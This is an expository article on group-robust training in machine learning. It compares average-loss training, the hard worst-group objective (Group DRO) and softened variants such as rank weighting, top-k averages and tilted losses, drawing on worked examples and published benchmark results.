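# Training for the worst group or for several weak groups: hard and softened worst-case objectives

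## Groups, average loss and the worst group

In supervised machine learning, a model learns from labelled examples to predict the label of a new input, such as the kind of bird in a photograph or the star rating of a review. Developers usually train the model to keep its average error low, and they report its average accuracy. A model with good average accuracy can still do very poorly on some of the people or situations in the data. Research on group robustness looks for ways to train and choose models that avoid this. The standard method concentrates on the single group with the worst results, while a softer one spreads the extra weight over several weak groups.

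A *group* is a labelled subset of the data. It may be all the reviews by one user, or all the tissue slides from one hospital. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, take as a group the patients who have had the same combination of medical tests. The *loss* of a prediction is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, and the *group loss* $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss over group $g$ of a model with parameters $\theta$. Ordinary training, called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), minimises the average loss over all examples. If group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the training data, that amounts to

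$$\min_\theta \sum_g p_g L_g(\theta).$$

A group with one per cent of the data therefore has one per cent of the influence on the model.

The usual illustration is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, so the background is an easy cue that is nearly always right. Two classes and two backgrounds give four groups, the smallest of which, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. A network trained by ERM reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but only 60.0% on its worst group, where random guessing would give about 50%. Average accuracy can hide such a failure because small groups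 contribute little to it. With groups in the training proportions, a model could misclassify every waterbird on land, 1.2% of the images, and still score 98.8%. Training accuracy did not reveal the problem either, since the network had fitted the training images of all four groups perfectly.

*Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy among the groups in an evaluation set. It suits data with four groups better than data with a thousand, where one unusual group is enough to set the figure. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness*, trained a model by ERM to predict star ratings and tested it on 1,334 Amazon reviewers who were not in the training data. Average accuracy was 71.9%, but accuracy for the worst reviewer was 12.0%, which is about nine correct predictions at about 75 reviews per person. Evaluations with many groups can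 instead use *10th-percentile accuracy*, the accuracy that about 90% of groups exceed, which was 53.3% here. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets in which the test data differ from the training data, also uses 10th-percentile accuracy for its version of the Amazon task.

### The worst case as a game

Accuracy changes in jumps as a model's parameters change, which makes it awkward to optimise directly. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) sets out the usual substitution: to raise worst-group accuracy, minimise the worst group's loss. This gives the *hard worst-case objective*, also called minimax:

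$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta).$$

There is an equivalent form, which the later literature mostly uses. Imagine a game between a learner, who chooses $\theta$, and an adversary, who chooses the proportions in which the groups will turn up. The adversary's choice is a list of weights $q_g$, none of them negative, that sum to one. The set of all such lists is the simplex, written $\Delta$, and the learner solves

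$$\min_\theta \max_{q \in \Delta} \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta).$$

ERM is the case where $q$ stays fixed at the training proportions $p$. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) describes the inner maximisation as a search for group mixtures with high loss.

The two forms agree because, against a given model, the adversary does best by putting all the weight on the group with the highest loss. Suppose three groups have losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. Equal weights give an average of about 0.43. Moving a tenth of the total weight from the second group to the third adds 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.06, and moving another tenth adds the same amount because the average is linear in the weights. Shifting weight to the third group keeps raising the average until that group has all of it, and the average is then 0.9. In general, a weighted average of the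 losses cannot exceed the largest loss, and it reaches it when all the weight is on the group with that loss, at a corner of the simplex. If two groups tie for worst, any split of the weight between them gives the same maximum.

Training on the hard objective can involve more than one group. The objective equals a single group's loss for a fixed model, but which group is worst can change as the model trains. Take a single parameter $\theta$ and two groups with losses $\theta^2$ and $(1-\theta)^2$. Training on the first group alone drives $\theta$ to 0 and the second group's loss to 1. The worst-case optimum is $\theta = 1/2$, where both losses are 1/4, and a weighted average with fixed weights has its minimum there only if each weight is one half. Sagawa and colleagues prove more generally that, for convex losses, the worst-case solution also minimises the average loss under some fixed weighting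 of the groups. As Liu and colleagues point out in a footnote, the practical algorithm for the hard objective also gives weight to several groups, with weights that depend exponentially on the losses.

Another difficulty is that the maximum compares raw losses, and a group's loss may be high because its inputs carry little information about the label. Putting more weight on such a group achieves nothing. Konti and colleagues therefore subtract from each group's loss an estimate of the lowest loss attainable for that group, and train for the group with the largest remainder, called the excess loss. This correction matters a good deal when the groups are patients with different tests on record, but less when the groups are about equally hard.

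### Where the objective came from

The hard form belongs to *distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO), which minimises a model's loss under the worst test distribution in some chosen set. Early versions for classification let an adversary choose that distribution by reweighting individual examples. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that this gains little. If the loss is the error rate, an adversary free to reweight any example puts more weight on whatever the model gets wrong, so the adversarial loss rises and falls with the ordinary error rate. As long as the adversarial loss stays below 100%, minimising it therefore gives the classifier that is best for the training distribution.

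Hu and colleagues fixed this by giving the adversary one weight per group. Each group's share of the data may change between training and test, but the contents of each group stay the same. The user chooses the groups based on knowledge of what is likely to change. Hu and colleagues also kept the adversary's shares within a set distance of the training shares. When that distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, the adversary multiplies each group's training share by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's loss, so no group's weight falls to zero. This is a *softened worst-case objective*, which minimises a weighted combination of group losses that gives extra weight to the weak groups.

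Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, applied the idea to language models, with topics as groups, and already averaged over a tail of topics. Their adversary may give a topic at most its training share divided by a constant $\alpha$. With ten equally common topics and $\alpha = 0.2$, the ceiling is 0.1/0.2, or one half, so the two worst topics get half the weight each. Their experiments used ten topics of unequal size, found by a clustering algorithm, and no $\alpha$ below 0.2, because smaller values could make the gradients unstable. They also measured each topic's loss against an estimate of how predictable its text is, and so anticipated the excess loss of Konti and colleagues. *Agnostic Federated Learning* (2019) presents much the same game for models trained on data held by many separate clients. Its adversary may choose from all mixtures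 of clients or from a restricted set of mixtures.

Sagawa and colleagues removed the ceiling, let the adversary range over the whole simplex, and supplied an algorithm that scales to large neural networks. This is *group distributionally robust optimisation*, or Group DRO. It did not work very well at first, because a large network can fit every training example. All the group losses then fall to nearly zero, and even the largest leaves almost nothing for training to correct. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond men are rare and the task is to recognise blond hair, Group DRO and ERM both ended at 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy reached 88.3% on CelebA and 86.0% on Waterbirds. ERM's best under any of their settings was 41.1% and 60.0%, respectively. Group DRO's average accuracy was three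 to four points lower than that of standard ERM.

Those large gains explain why the method became a common baseline. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) still includes it as one. But on both datasets, the test groups were the same as the training groups.

### Familiar groups and new ones

Koh and colleagues distinguish two situations. In the first, which they call subpopulation shift, every test group also appears in training and only the proportions differ. For example, a filter for toxic comments must work for comments mentioning each of several demographic groups, some of them rare in the training data. In the second, which they call domain generalisation, the test and training groups don't overlap, as when a model is trained on data from some hospitals and used in another. Test groups are *seen* in the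 first situation and *unseen* in the second. Some cases mix the two, such as satellite images that show regions from the training data but were taken in later years.

If all the groups were seen in training, the average loss under any new proportions $q$ cannot exceed the worst group's loss. By lowering the worst group's loss, the hard objective therefore lowers the limit on the average loss for every $q$. This guarantee applies to the true group losses, and the losses measured in training can be far lower, as they were on CelebA. The guarantee does not extend to an unseen group, because its loss is not an average of the training groups' losses and may be higher than any of them.

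The results in *WILDS* roughly match this prediction. On the toxic-comment data, the only one of the ten datasets where the shift is purely a change in proportions, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 56.0% to 70.0%. It did not beat ERM on any of the other nine. Some of the differences are well within the noise, such as 53.3% against ERM's 53.8% at the 10th percentile of Amazon reviewers, but others are not. On photographs from unfamiliar camera traps, the score (an average over animal species) fell from ERM's 31.0 to 23.9.

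What might go wrong is easiest to see in the satellite data, where the model must name the type of building or land use in a picture. Koh and colleagues trained on pictures from before 2013 and tested on other locations, both from the same years and from 2016 onwards. The accuracies of the ERM model, in per cent, were:

| Region | Before 2013 | From 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 58.4 | 55.6 |
| Asia | 58.9 | 55.4 |
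| Americas | 61.4 | 55.7 |
| Africa | 69.1 | 32.3 |
| Oceania | 69.9 | 59.1 |

Africa went from second best to worst by more than twenty points. An adversary choosing among regions in 2013 would have put its weight on Europe or Asia, and the learner would have prepared for the wrong failure. (The Group DRO run on this dataset used years as its groups, so its own poor result, 30.8% on the worst region against ERM's 32.3%, does not test that choice.)

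Liu and colleagues' main complaint against the hard objective is that training or choosing a model by its worst known group assumes that this group resembles the worst future group. It also ignores what could be learned from the other weak groups. They propose weighting several weak groups by rank, in the hope that what those groups share will generalize better than the peculiarities of one. This is reasonable, particularly with hundreds of reviewers, where luck partly determines which one is worst. But it still assumes, though less strongly, that the known weak groups resemble the worst future group. Africa was not among the weak regions before 2013, so an objective that gave more weight to the three weakest would have missed it too.

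These methods can also help on groups that were absent from training. Oren and colleagues trained on a mixture of news and Yelp reviews and tested on TripAdvisor hotel reviews. Training with their tail average lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, by 4 points compared with ordinary training. Hotel reviews are much like restaurant reviews, though, and the methods probably help most on unseen groups that resemble some part of the training data.

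Building or judging such a model involves four decisions, which can be made separately. The objective sets how much each group's loss should count. The weight update is the rule that changes the group weights during training. Group DRO's rule, for example, gradually raises the weights of groups with high loss. Two rules for the same objective may behave quite differently. The model-selection score determines which of many training runs to keep and when to stop. It can differ from the objective, since one can train by ERM and still select on weak groups. Selecting on weak groups requires enough validation examples from them. Sagawa and colleagues gave Waterbirds a validation set in which each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, and warn that tuning would be noisier without this balance. Delzer and Bender, who kept the imbalance in their validation set, found that the scarcity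 of minority examples made selection unreliable. The fourth decision is the test, which should contain seen or unseen groups depending on where the model will be used.

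## Writing the objective: from the average to the worst group

The average loss and the worst group's loss are the two ends of a range, and most softened objectives lie between them. A small example shows what is at stake. Suppose models A and B have the following losses on five groups, listed from worst to best:

| Model | Worst | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
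| B | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

B's worst loss is slightly lower than A's, so B is better under the hard worst-case objective. But B's next three losses are at least twice A's. Anyone choosing a softened objective has to decide how much of that increase to accept for an improvement of 0.05 in the worst group's loss.

### Weights by rank

Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, put many of the possible answers into one formula. Take $m$ groups, sort their losses from largest to smallest, and write $L_{(i)}(\theta)$ for the $i$-th largest. Choose weights $\alpha_1 \ge \alpha_2 \ge \dots \ge \alpha_m \ge 0$ that sum to one, and solve

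$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^m \alpha_i L_{(i)}(\theta).$$

This is *rank weighting*. Each weight is tied to a position in the ranking of groups by loss, so a group's weight changes when its loss overtakes another group's during training.

Equal weights of $1/m$ give the plain mean over groups. (This is the same as ERM only if the groups are equally large.) Putting all the weight on the first place gives the hard objective. Weights of $1/k$ on the first $k$ places give the *top-k average*. Liu and colleagues use weights proportional to $1/\log_2(i+1)$, which they take from *discounted cumulative gain* (DCG), a score for search engines in which the first results count most. For five groups, after scaling to sum to one, these weights are about 0.34, 0.21, 0.17, 0.15 and 0.13. The two models then score as follows:

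| Weights | A | B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.44 | 0.70 | A |
| DCG | 0.53 | 0.74 | A |
| Top-2 average | 0.65 | 0.825 | A |
| Worst group only | 0.90 | 0.85 | B |

Subtracting one row of losses from the other shows how extreme the weights must be before B wins. B has the lower score only if

$$\alpha_1 > 8\alpha_2 + 9\alpha_3 + 9\alpha_4 + \alpha_5.$$

The worst place must therefore have more than eight times the weight of the second, even if the other three have zero weight. With DCG weights, the ratio is only about 1.6.

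Very steep weights, with $\alpha_1$ far above $\alpha_2$, $\alpha_2$ far above $\alpha_3$ and so on, correspond to *lexicographic minimax*. This rule minimizes the worst loss, as the plain maximum does, but then breaks ties by minimizing the second-worst loss, then the third, and so on. Any fixed set of weights only approximates the rule. For example, if each weight is a tenth of the one before, a model with a worst loss of 0.91 and a second-worst loss of 0.40 beats one with 0.90 and 0.60 (other losses being equal), even though the second model ranks higher under lexicographic minimax.

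### An adversary with fewer choices

Like the hard objective, rank weighting is a game against an adversary, but one with fewer choices. The adversary receives the list $\alpha$ and may hand out its entries to the groups in any order, or use a weighted average of several such orders. The set of all these choices is the *permutahedron* of $\alpha$, written $P(\alpha)$ here, and

$$\sum_{i=1}^m \alpha_i L_{(i)}(\theta) = \max_{q \in P(\alpha)} \sum_{g} q_g L_g(\theta).$$

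For three groups and $\alpha = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$, the permutahedron is a hexagon inside the triangular simplex, with one corner for each of the six orderings of the weights. For $\alpha = (1, 0, 0)$ it is the whole triangle, and for equal weights it shrinks to a point, so the adversary has no choice.

The two sides of the equation agree because the adversary maximizes the total by giving larger weights to larger losses. If a group with loss 0.3 has weight 0.6 and a group with loss 0.9 has weight 0.1, swapping the weights raises the total by (0.6 − 0.1) × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.30. Repeating such swaps until the weights and losses are in the same order gives the sorted sum.

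This also explains why the weights must not increase down the list. Suppose each group's loss is a convex function of $\theta$, as it is for a linear model with the usual losses. Every local minimum of a convex function is a global minimum, so gradient methods cannot get stuck at a worse one. For any one assignment of weights to groups, the objective is a sum of convex functions with non-negative weights, which is convex. The adversary takes the maximum over all the assignments, and a maximum of convex functions is also convex. If the weights increase, the sorted sum is no longer that maximum, and the argument fails. In the earlier example of two groups with losses $\theta^2$ and $(1-\theta)^2$, the weights (0, 1) count only the smaller loss, and the objective has separate minima at 0 and 1 with a hump between them.

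To train with such an objective, one sorts the losses at each step, holds the weights fixed and adds up the weighted gradients, $\sum_i \alpha_i \nabla L_{(i)}(\theta)$. *Convergence of empirical subgradients for optimal transport-based objectives* (2026) uses this rule for individual examples, where the objective is called spectral risk, and notes that the result is a valid subgradient, a substitute for the gradient at points where the ranking changes and the objective has a kink. The rule relies on sorting by loss, so if a method ranks groups by accuracy, as Discounted Rank Upweighting (DRU) does, it may give its largest weight to a group without the largest loss, and the convexity argument then does not cover it.

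### Capping the weights

The top-k average has an even simpler adversary, which may choose any weights up to $1/k$ per group. Soma and colleagues write this cap as $1/(pm)$, where $p$ is the fraction of groups that should count. With ten groups and $p = 0.25$, the cap is 0.4, so the worst two groups get 0.4 each and the third-worst gets the remaining 0.2. For topics of equal size, this is the same cap that Oren and colleagues used in language modelling, with $p$ in place of their $\alpha$.

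The value of this objective is the mean loss over the worst fraction $p$ of the groups, known as the *superquantile* or *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). There is a formula for it that needs no sorting:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_p(\theta) = \min_c \left\{ c + \frac{1}{pm} \sum_{g} \max(L_g(\theta) - c,\ 0) \right\}.$$

Only groups with losses above the threshold $c$ contribute to the sum. For model A and $p = 2/5$, only the worst group is above the threshold of 0.40, and the formula gives 0.40 + 0.50/2 = 0.65, the top-2 average. In training, one can minimise over $c$ and $\theta$ together. The same formula works with single examples in place of groups, but Hu and colleagues' objection to reweighting single examples then applies.

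*Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where the cap changes the answer a good deal. Each of the sixteen groups is a coin that lands on 1 or 0. One coin is fair, and the others land on 1 with probabilities from 0.86 to 1.00. The model predicts the same number $w$, between 0 and 1, for every toss, and the loss is the squared error. At $w = 0.5$ the loss is 0.25 on every toss, so all sixteen groups tie. Any other $w$ increases the fair coin's loss, so the hard objective has its minimum at 0.5. The top-5 average has its minimum at $w = 0.8$, where the fair coin's loss rises from 0.25 to 0.34 and the average loss on the other fifteen falls from 0.25 to 0.082.

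The fair coin dominates the maximum because it is unpredictable. Training on the excess loss of Konti and colleagues would correct for this and give $w = 0.75$, close to the top-5 answer. A cap instead limits the influence of any extreme group, whatever the reason for its high loss, and needs no estimate of how predictable the group is. But it can also reduce the weight of a group that the model could have served better, and an unpredictable group still takes $1/k$ of the weight. Soma and colleagues say that $p$ should be well above the fraction of outlier groups, so that ordinary groups are sure to be among those that count. They have in mind algorithm-generated groups, some of which may be meaningless.

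A further option is to mix the average with the maximum. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, fine-tune language models on people's choices between pairs of responses, where different groups of people may prefer different things. They acknowledge that their main objective, the worst group's loss, might be too conservative and harm average performance, and in an appendix they propose

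$$(1-\chi) \sum_g \mu_g L_g(\theta) + \chi \max_g L_g(\theta),$$

with fixed group weights $\mu_g$ and a number $\chi$ between 0 and 1. The adversary controls only a share $\chi$ of the total weight. If the $\mu_g$ are equal, this is rank weighting again, with $\alpha_1 = \chi + (1-\chi)/m$ and $(1-\chi)/m$ for every other place. In the example, A scores $0.44 + 0.46\chi$ and B scores $0.70 + 0.15\chi$, so B wins only when $\chi$ exceeds 0.84. Compared with a top-k average, the mixture has the advantage that no group's weight ever falls to zero. On the other hand, it treats the second-worst group exactly like the best one.

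### What more groups cost in training

The number of groups also affects how much data it takes to solve the problem. The usual analysis assumes convex losses and lets the algorithm draw an example from any group it likes. Let $T$ be the number of draws, $M$ the largest possible loss, $G$ a limit on how steeply the loss can change with $\theta$, and $D$ the diameter of the set of allowed parameters. The error is the amount by which the returned model's worst-group loss exceeds the best achievable one. Soma and colleagues compare the following expected errors, leaving out constant factors:

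| Method for the hard objective | Error after $T$ draws | Draws for error $\epsilon$, by number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | $m\sqrt{(G^2D^2 + M^2 \log m)/T}$ | $m^2 \log m / \epsilon^2$ |
| Soma and colleagues, entropy version | $\sqrt{(G^2D^2 + M^2 m \log m)/T}$ | $m \log m / \epsilon^2$ |
| Soma and colleagues, Tsallis version | $\sqrt{(G^2D^2 + M^2 m)/T}$ | $m / \epsilon^2$ |

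The names of the last two methods refer to the function that keeps the weights from moving too fast. Ignoring the logarithms, going from 10 groups to 1,000 multiplies the required draws by 10,000 in the first row and by 100 in the others. The difference comes from how the algorithms choose the next group. Sagawa and colleagues' analysis assumes that the algorithm picks groups uniformly at random. It must then multiply what it observes by $m$ to get the right answer on average, which also multiplies the noise. Soma and colleagues pick each group with probability equal to its current weight, so the update to the model needs no such factor.

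They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of $M\sqrt{m/T}$ on every problem of this kind, so some dependence on the number of groups is unavoidable. *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) looks for smaller sample requirements on problems that satisfy a sparsity condition. The lower bound does not rule these out because it applies to the hardest problems.

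Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization*, dispute the proofs for the faster methods because Soma and colleagues compare the returned model with an adversary whose weights are fixed before the draws. The real adversary chooses its weights after seeing the model. Suppose that half of all training runs end with losses of 0.4 and 0.2 on two groups, and the other half with 0.2 and 0.4. The expected loss on each group is 0.3, but the worst-group loss is 0.4 in every run. The objection seems right, so that argument does not prove the $m/\epsilon^2$ guarantee. Zhang and colleagues give a different algorithm that needs on the order of $m \log m / \epsilon^2$ draws with high probability. They accept the lower bound, so the number of draws required is known up to a logarithmic factor.

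In experiments by Soma and colleagues, both of their newer algorithms did converge faster than the one by Sagawa and colleagues. One task was to predict from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, using linear models and six groups defined by race and gender. On artificial data with 10, 50 and 100 groups, the difference in speed grew with the number of groups.

Softening the objective does not make the problem harder. Soma and colleagues state the same rate for every rank-weighted objective as for the hard one, though by the same kind of proof. For the top-k average, Zhang and colleagues need on the order of $m \log(m/k)/\epsilon^2$ draws. With 1,252 groups, the logarithm falls from 7.1 at $k = 1$ to 2.3 at $k = 125$. This saving is modest, so speed is not much of a reason to choose one objective over the other.

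Real groups have fixed sizes, so an algorithm cannot keep drawing fresh examples from a group of 56 images. One of Zhang and colleagues' methods for this situation draws from each group in proportion to its size. It converges faster on the large groups, but only by changing the objective. It multiplies each group's loss by the group's size relative to the largest group before taking the maximum, so the loss of a group a tenth as large is divided by ten. This is a serious drawback for anyone who chose worst-case training to protect small groups.

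### Weights by the size of the loss

Another family of softened objectives uses the losses themselves to set the weights. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, study an objective that, for equally weighted groups, is

$$F_t(\theta) = \frac{1}{t} \log\left( \frac{1}{m} \sum_g e^{t L_g(\theta)} \right).$$

The number $t$ is the *tilt*. As $t$ approaches 0 the objective approaches the mean, and as $t$ grows it approaches the maximum. (Negative tilts lean towards the best groups or examples instead, and Li and colleagues use them to ignore noisy data.) The gradient is a weighted average of the group gradients, with the weights

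$$w_g = \frac{e^{t L_g(\theta)}}{\sum_j e^{t L_j(\theta)}}.$$

This formula is the *softmax*. The ratio of two groups' weights depends only on the difference between their losses. At $t = 10$, a difference of 0.1 makes the ratio 2.7, and a difference of 0.5 makes it 148.

In the two-model example, the better model changes as the tilt rises:

| Tilt $t$ | A | B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.471 | 0.719 | A |
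| 5 | 0.620 | 0.762 | A |
| 15 | 0.793 | 0.794 | A |
| 16 | 0.799 | 0.796 | B |
| 50 | 0.868 | 0.821 | B |

The tilted objective is also a game. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2023), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, give the equivalent form

$$F_t(\theta) = \max_{q \in \Delta} \left\{ \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta) - \frac{1}{t} \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, u) \right\},$$

where $u$ is the uniform list of weights and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The adversary may choose any weights but pays for moving away from equal ones, and a larger tilt makes the movement cheaper. Under the fixed limit on the divergence that Hu and colleagues set, the tilt instead varies with the losses so that the adversary stays within the limit. The penalised form remains in current use: *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) adopts it to train speech models, with a parameter $\lambda$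 that plays the role of $1/t$.

How close is the tilted objective to the worst group's loss? The average of the exponentials cannot exceed the largest of them, and it is at least $1/m$ times the largest. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives

$$\max_g L_g(\theta) - \frac{\log m}{t} \ \le\ F_t(\theta)\ \le\ \max_g L_g(\theta).$$

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the same margin, $(\log m)/t$, to justify a soft worst-group objective for training language models to reason. The margin grows with the number of groups. At $t = 10$, it is 0.14 for four groups and 0.71 for the 1,252 reviewers in the Amazon training data of Liu and colleagues. The gap between the worst loss and the tilted objective can nearly reach this limit. If one reviewer has a loss of 1 and all the others have 0, the tilted objective is 0.29.

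The margin alone overstates the softness, because subtracting a constant from an objective does not change which model minimises it. The weights are a better measure. Suppose the worst group's loss is 0.5 above that of every other group, and $t = 10$. The worst group gets 98% of the weight if there are four groups, but only 11% if there are 1,252, because the small weights of the other groups add up. Raising its share back to 98% would take a tilt of about 22. So a tilt that worked well on four groups is no guide to the right value for a thousand users. By contrast, adding easy groups leaves a top-k average with fixed $k$ unchanged.

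The margin can also depend on group sizes. In their group version, Li and colleagues multiply each exponential by the group's share of the data, so a tilt near 0 gives ERM rather than the plain mean over groups. If the worst group has share $s$, the margin becomes $\log(1/s)/t$. For the smallest group in Waterbirds and $t = 10$, this is 0.45 instead of 0.14. Anyone comparing tilts across papers therefore has to check which version each paper uses.

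For generalised linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, Li and colleagues prove that raising a positive tilt never increases the trained model's largest loss and never lowers its average loss. Adjusting the tilt can therefore trade one for the other. The tilted objective stays convex if the losses are convex, and unlike rank weighting it has no kinks. But its curvature grows with the tilt. With the losses $\theta^2$ and $(1-\theta)^2$, the second derivative at $\theta = 1/2$ is $2 + t$. At $t = 100$ that is 51 times the curvature of the plain average, and the largest stable step of gradient descent is smaller by the same factor. Li and colleagues nevertheless report that their solvers needed at most twice as many iterations as ERM at the tilts they tried, up to 200.

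### Two meanings of soft-minimax

The word *soft-minimax* can refer to either family. Liu and colleagues use it for rank weighting, while it would describe the tilted objective just as well, and a reader who meets the term should look for the formula. The weights that the two families give to models A and B show why:

| Group's place | DCG, either model | Tilt 5, model A | Tilt 5, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
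| Worst | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| 2nd | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| 3rd | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 4th | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Best | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Ranks ignore the size of the gaps between groups, and exponentials do not. For model A, where one group is far worse than the rest, a tilt of 5 comes close to the hard objective. For model B it spreads the weight over four groups with similar losses and almost ignores the one that is doing well. The DCG weights are the same in both cases. (A very large loss still has a large effect on a rank-weighted score, because the score adds up the losses themselves. Only the weight is indifferent to its size.)

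Which behaviour is better depends on why the gaps exist. If a large gap means that the model performs badly for people it could serve well, the exponential usefully focuses training on them. If the group is unpredictable, like the fair coin, or has noisy labels, the exponential wastes training effort on it, and rank weights limit the waste. Rank weights are less suitable when gaps are small, because two reviewers with nearly equal losses can receive clearly different weights. The weights also jump when the reviewers change places, perhaps only because of chance in a few dozen reviews.

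The scale of the losses also affects the softmax weights, but not the rank weights. Multiplying every loss by ten changes the softmax weights as much as multiplying the tilt by ten. As a large network fits its data, all the losses can shrink, which gradually makes the softmax weights more even. Once two groups have losses of 0.010 and 0.002, a tilt of 10 gives the worse one only 8% more weight than the other. If they are the two worst groups, DCG weights still give the worse one 58% more, as at the start of training.

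## Deciding how many weak groups to count

The main decision in choosing an objective between the plain mean and the maximum is how many weak groups should influence it. In the top-k average, this number is $k$. A larger $k$ protects the worst group less, but a smaller $k$ makes the model depend more on a group that may be noisy or impossible to improve.

### The price of each choice

Write $T_k(\theta)$ for the top-k average. If no loss is negative, the worst group's loss cannot exceed the sum of the $k$ largest losses, so

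$$\max_g L_g(\theta) \le k\, T_k(\theta).$$

A top-3 average loss of 0.5 therefore allows the worst group's loss to reach 1.5 in the extreme case where the next two groups have zero loss. If no group's loss can get below 0.3, the limit falls to 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9. With other rank weights, the worst group's loss can be up to $1/\alpha_1$ times the weighted average, instead of $k$ times. For DCG weights, this factor is about 2.9 with five groups but about 148 with 1,252 reviewers, so a good DCG-weighted score puts almost no limit on the worst reviewer's loss.

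The same factor limits the damage from training on the softer objective. Let $\theta_k$ minimise the top-k average and $\theta_1$ the worst group's loss. Then

$$\max_g L_g(\theta_k) \le k\,T_k(\theta_k) \le k\,T_k(\theta_1) \le k \max_g L_g(\theta_1).$$

If the best achievable worst-group loss is 0.6, exact top-3 training ends with a worst group at 1.8 or below.

The hard objective has a different cost. Suppose there are ten groups, and no model can bring the loss of one of them below 0.9:

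| Model | Unlearnable group | Each of the other nine | Worst loss | Top-3 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| E | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.44 |

C and D tie under the hard objective, although nine groups do far better under D. Once the unlearnable group reaches its minimum of 0.9, all the weight is on a group whose gradient is zero, so training can stop with the other nine still at 0.8. Soma and colleagues warn that a few outlier groups can make the objective trivial in this way. Lexicographic minimax would choose D over C, but it would also choose C over E because C is 0.01 better on the unlearnable group. The top-3 average ranks D and E well ahead of C.

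### A few large groups that recur

The hard objective is easiest to justify when there are few groups, each has plenty of data, and all of them will appear again at test time. The developer can then measure each group's loss well, and the guarantee for new group proportions applies. There is also little room to soften the objective, since a top-2 average over four groups already includes half of them.

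Even here, a good worst-group result may not require the hard objective. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared Group DRO with two ways of balancing the groups. Subsampling discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest, while reweighting draws examples so that each group appears equally often on average. Either way, training aims at the plain mean over groups, which is the softest objective in the range. They tried 50 random combinations of training settings for each method, ran each five times, and selected models by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The worst-group accuracies on test data, in per cent, were:

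| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Reweighting | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO's higher mean comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, subsampling averages 82.2% and Group DRO 81.3%, and the differences between the methods that use group labels are not statistically significant. Subsampling was also faster, taking 5 minutes per pass through the data compared with 39 for Group DRO.

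In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or does neither. The misleading cue is a negation word such as "never", which is more common in contradictions. Only 7% of the sentence pairs contain one, so a model still has to learn the rest of the task, and Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing removes too much of the data needed for that. Subsampling keeps a similar share of both datasets, 4.4% of the MultiNLI pairs and 4.7% of the Waterbirds images, yet it had the best score on Waterbirds. A likely reason for the difference is that judging sentences takes more data than telling two kinds of bird apart.

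Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021), in *Focus on the Common Good*, found much the same pattern. Giving small groups a fixed extra weight produced worst-group accuracies of 86.9% on Waterbirds and 84.3% on CelebA, close to Group DRO's 85.0% and 86.1%. On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, compared with 76.6% for Group DRO.

Piratla and colleagues also report that Group DRO did worse than ERM on four of five tasks from *WILDS*, but three of those four test unseen groups. The fourth task is to predict economic well-being from satellite images in seen groups, scored by the correlation between predicted and true values in the worst group. Group DRO scored 0.54 and ERM 0.57, with standard deviations of 0.11 and 0.07 over five splits of the data. This is weak evidence that Group DRO harms seen groups, especially given its 14-point gain on toxic comments, the other task with seen groups.

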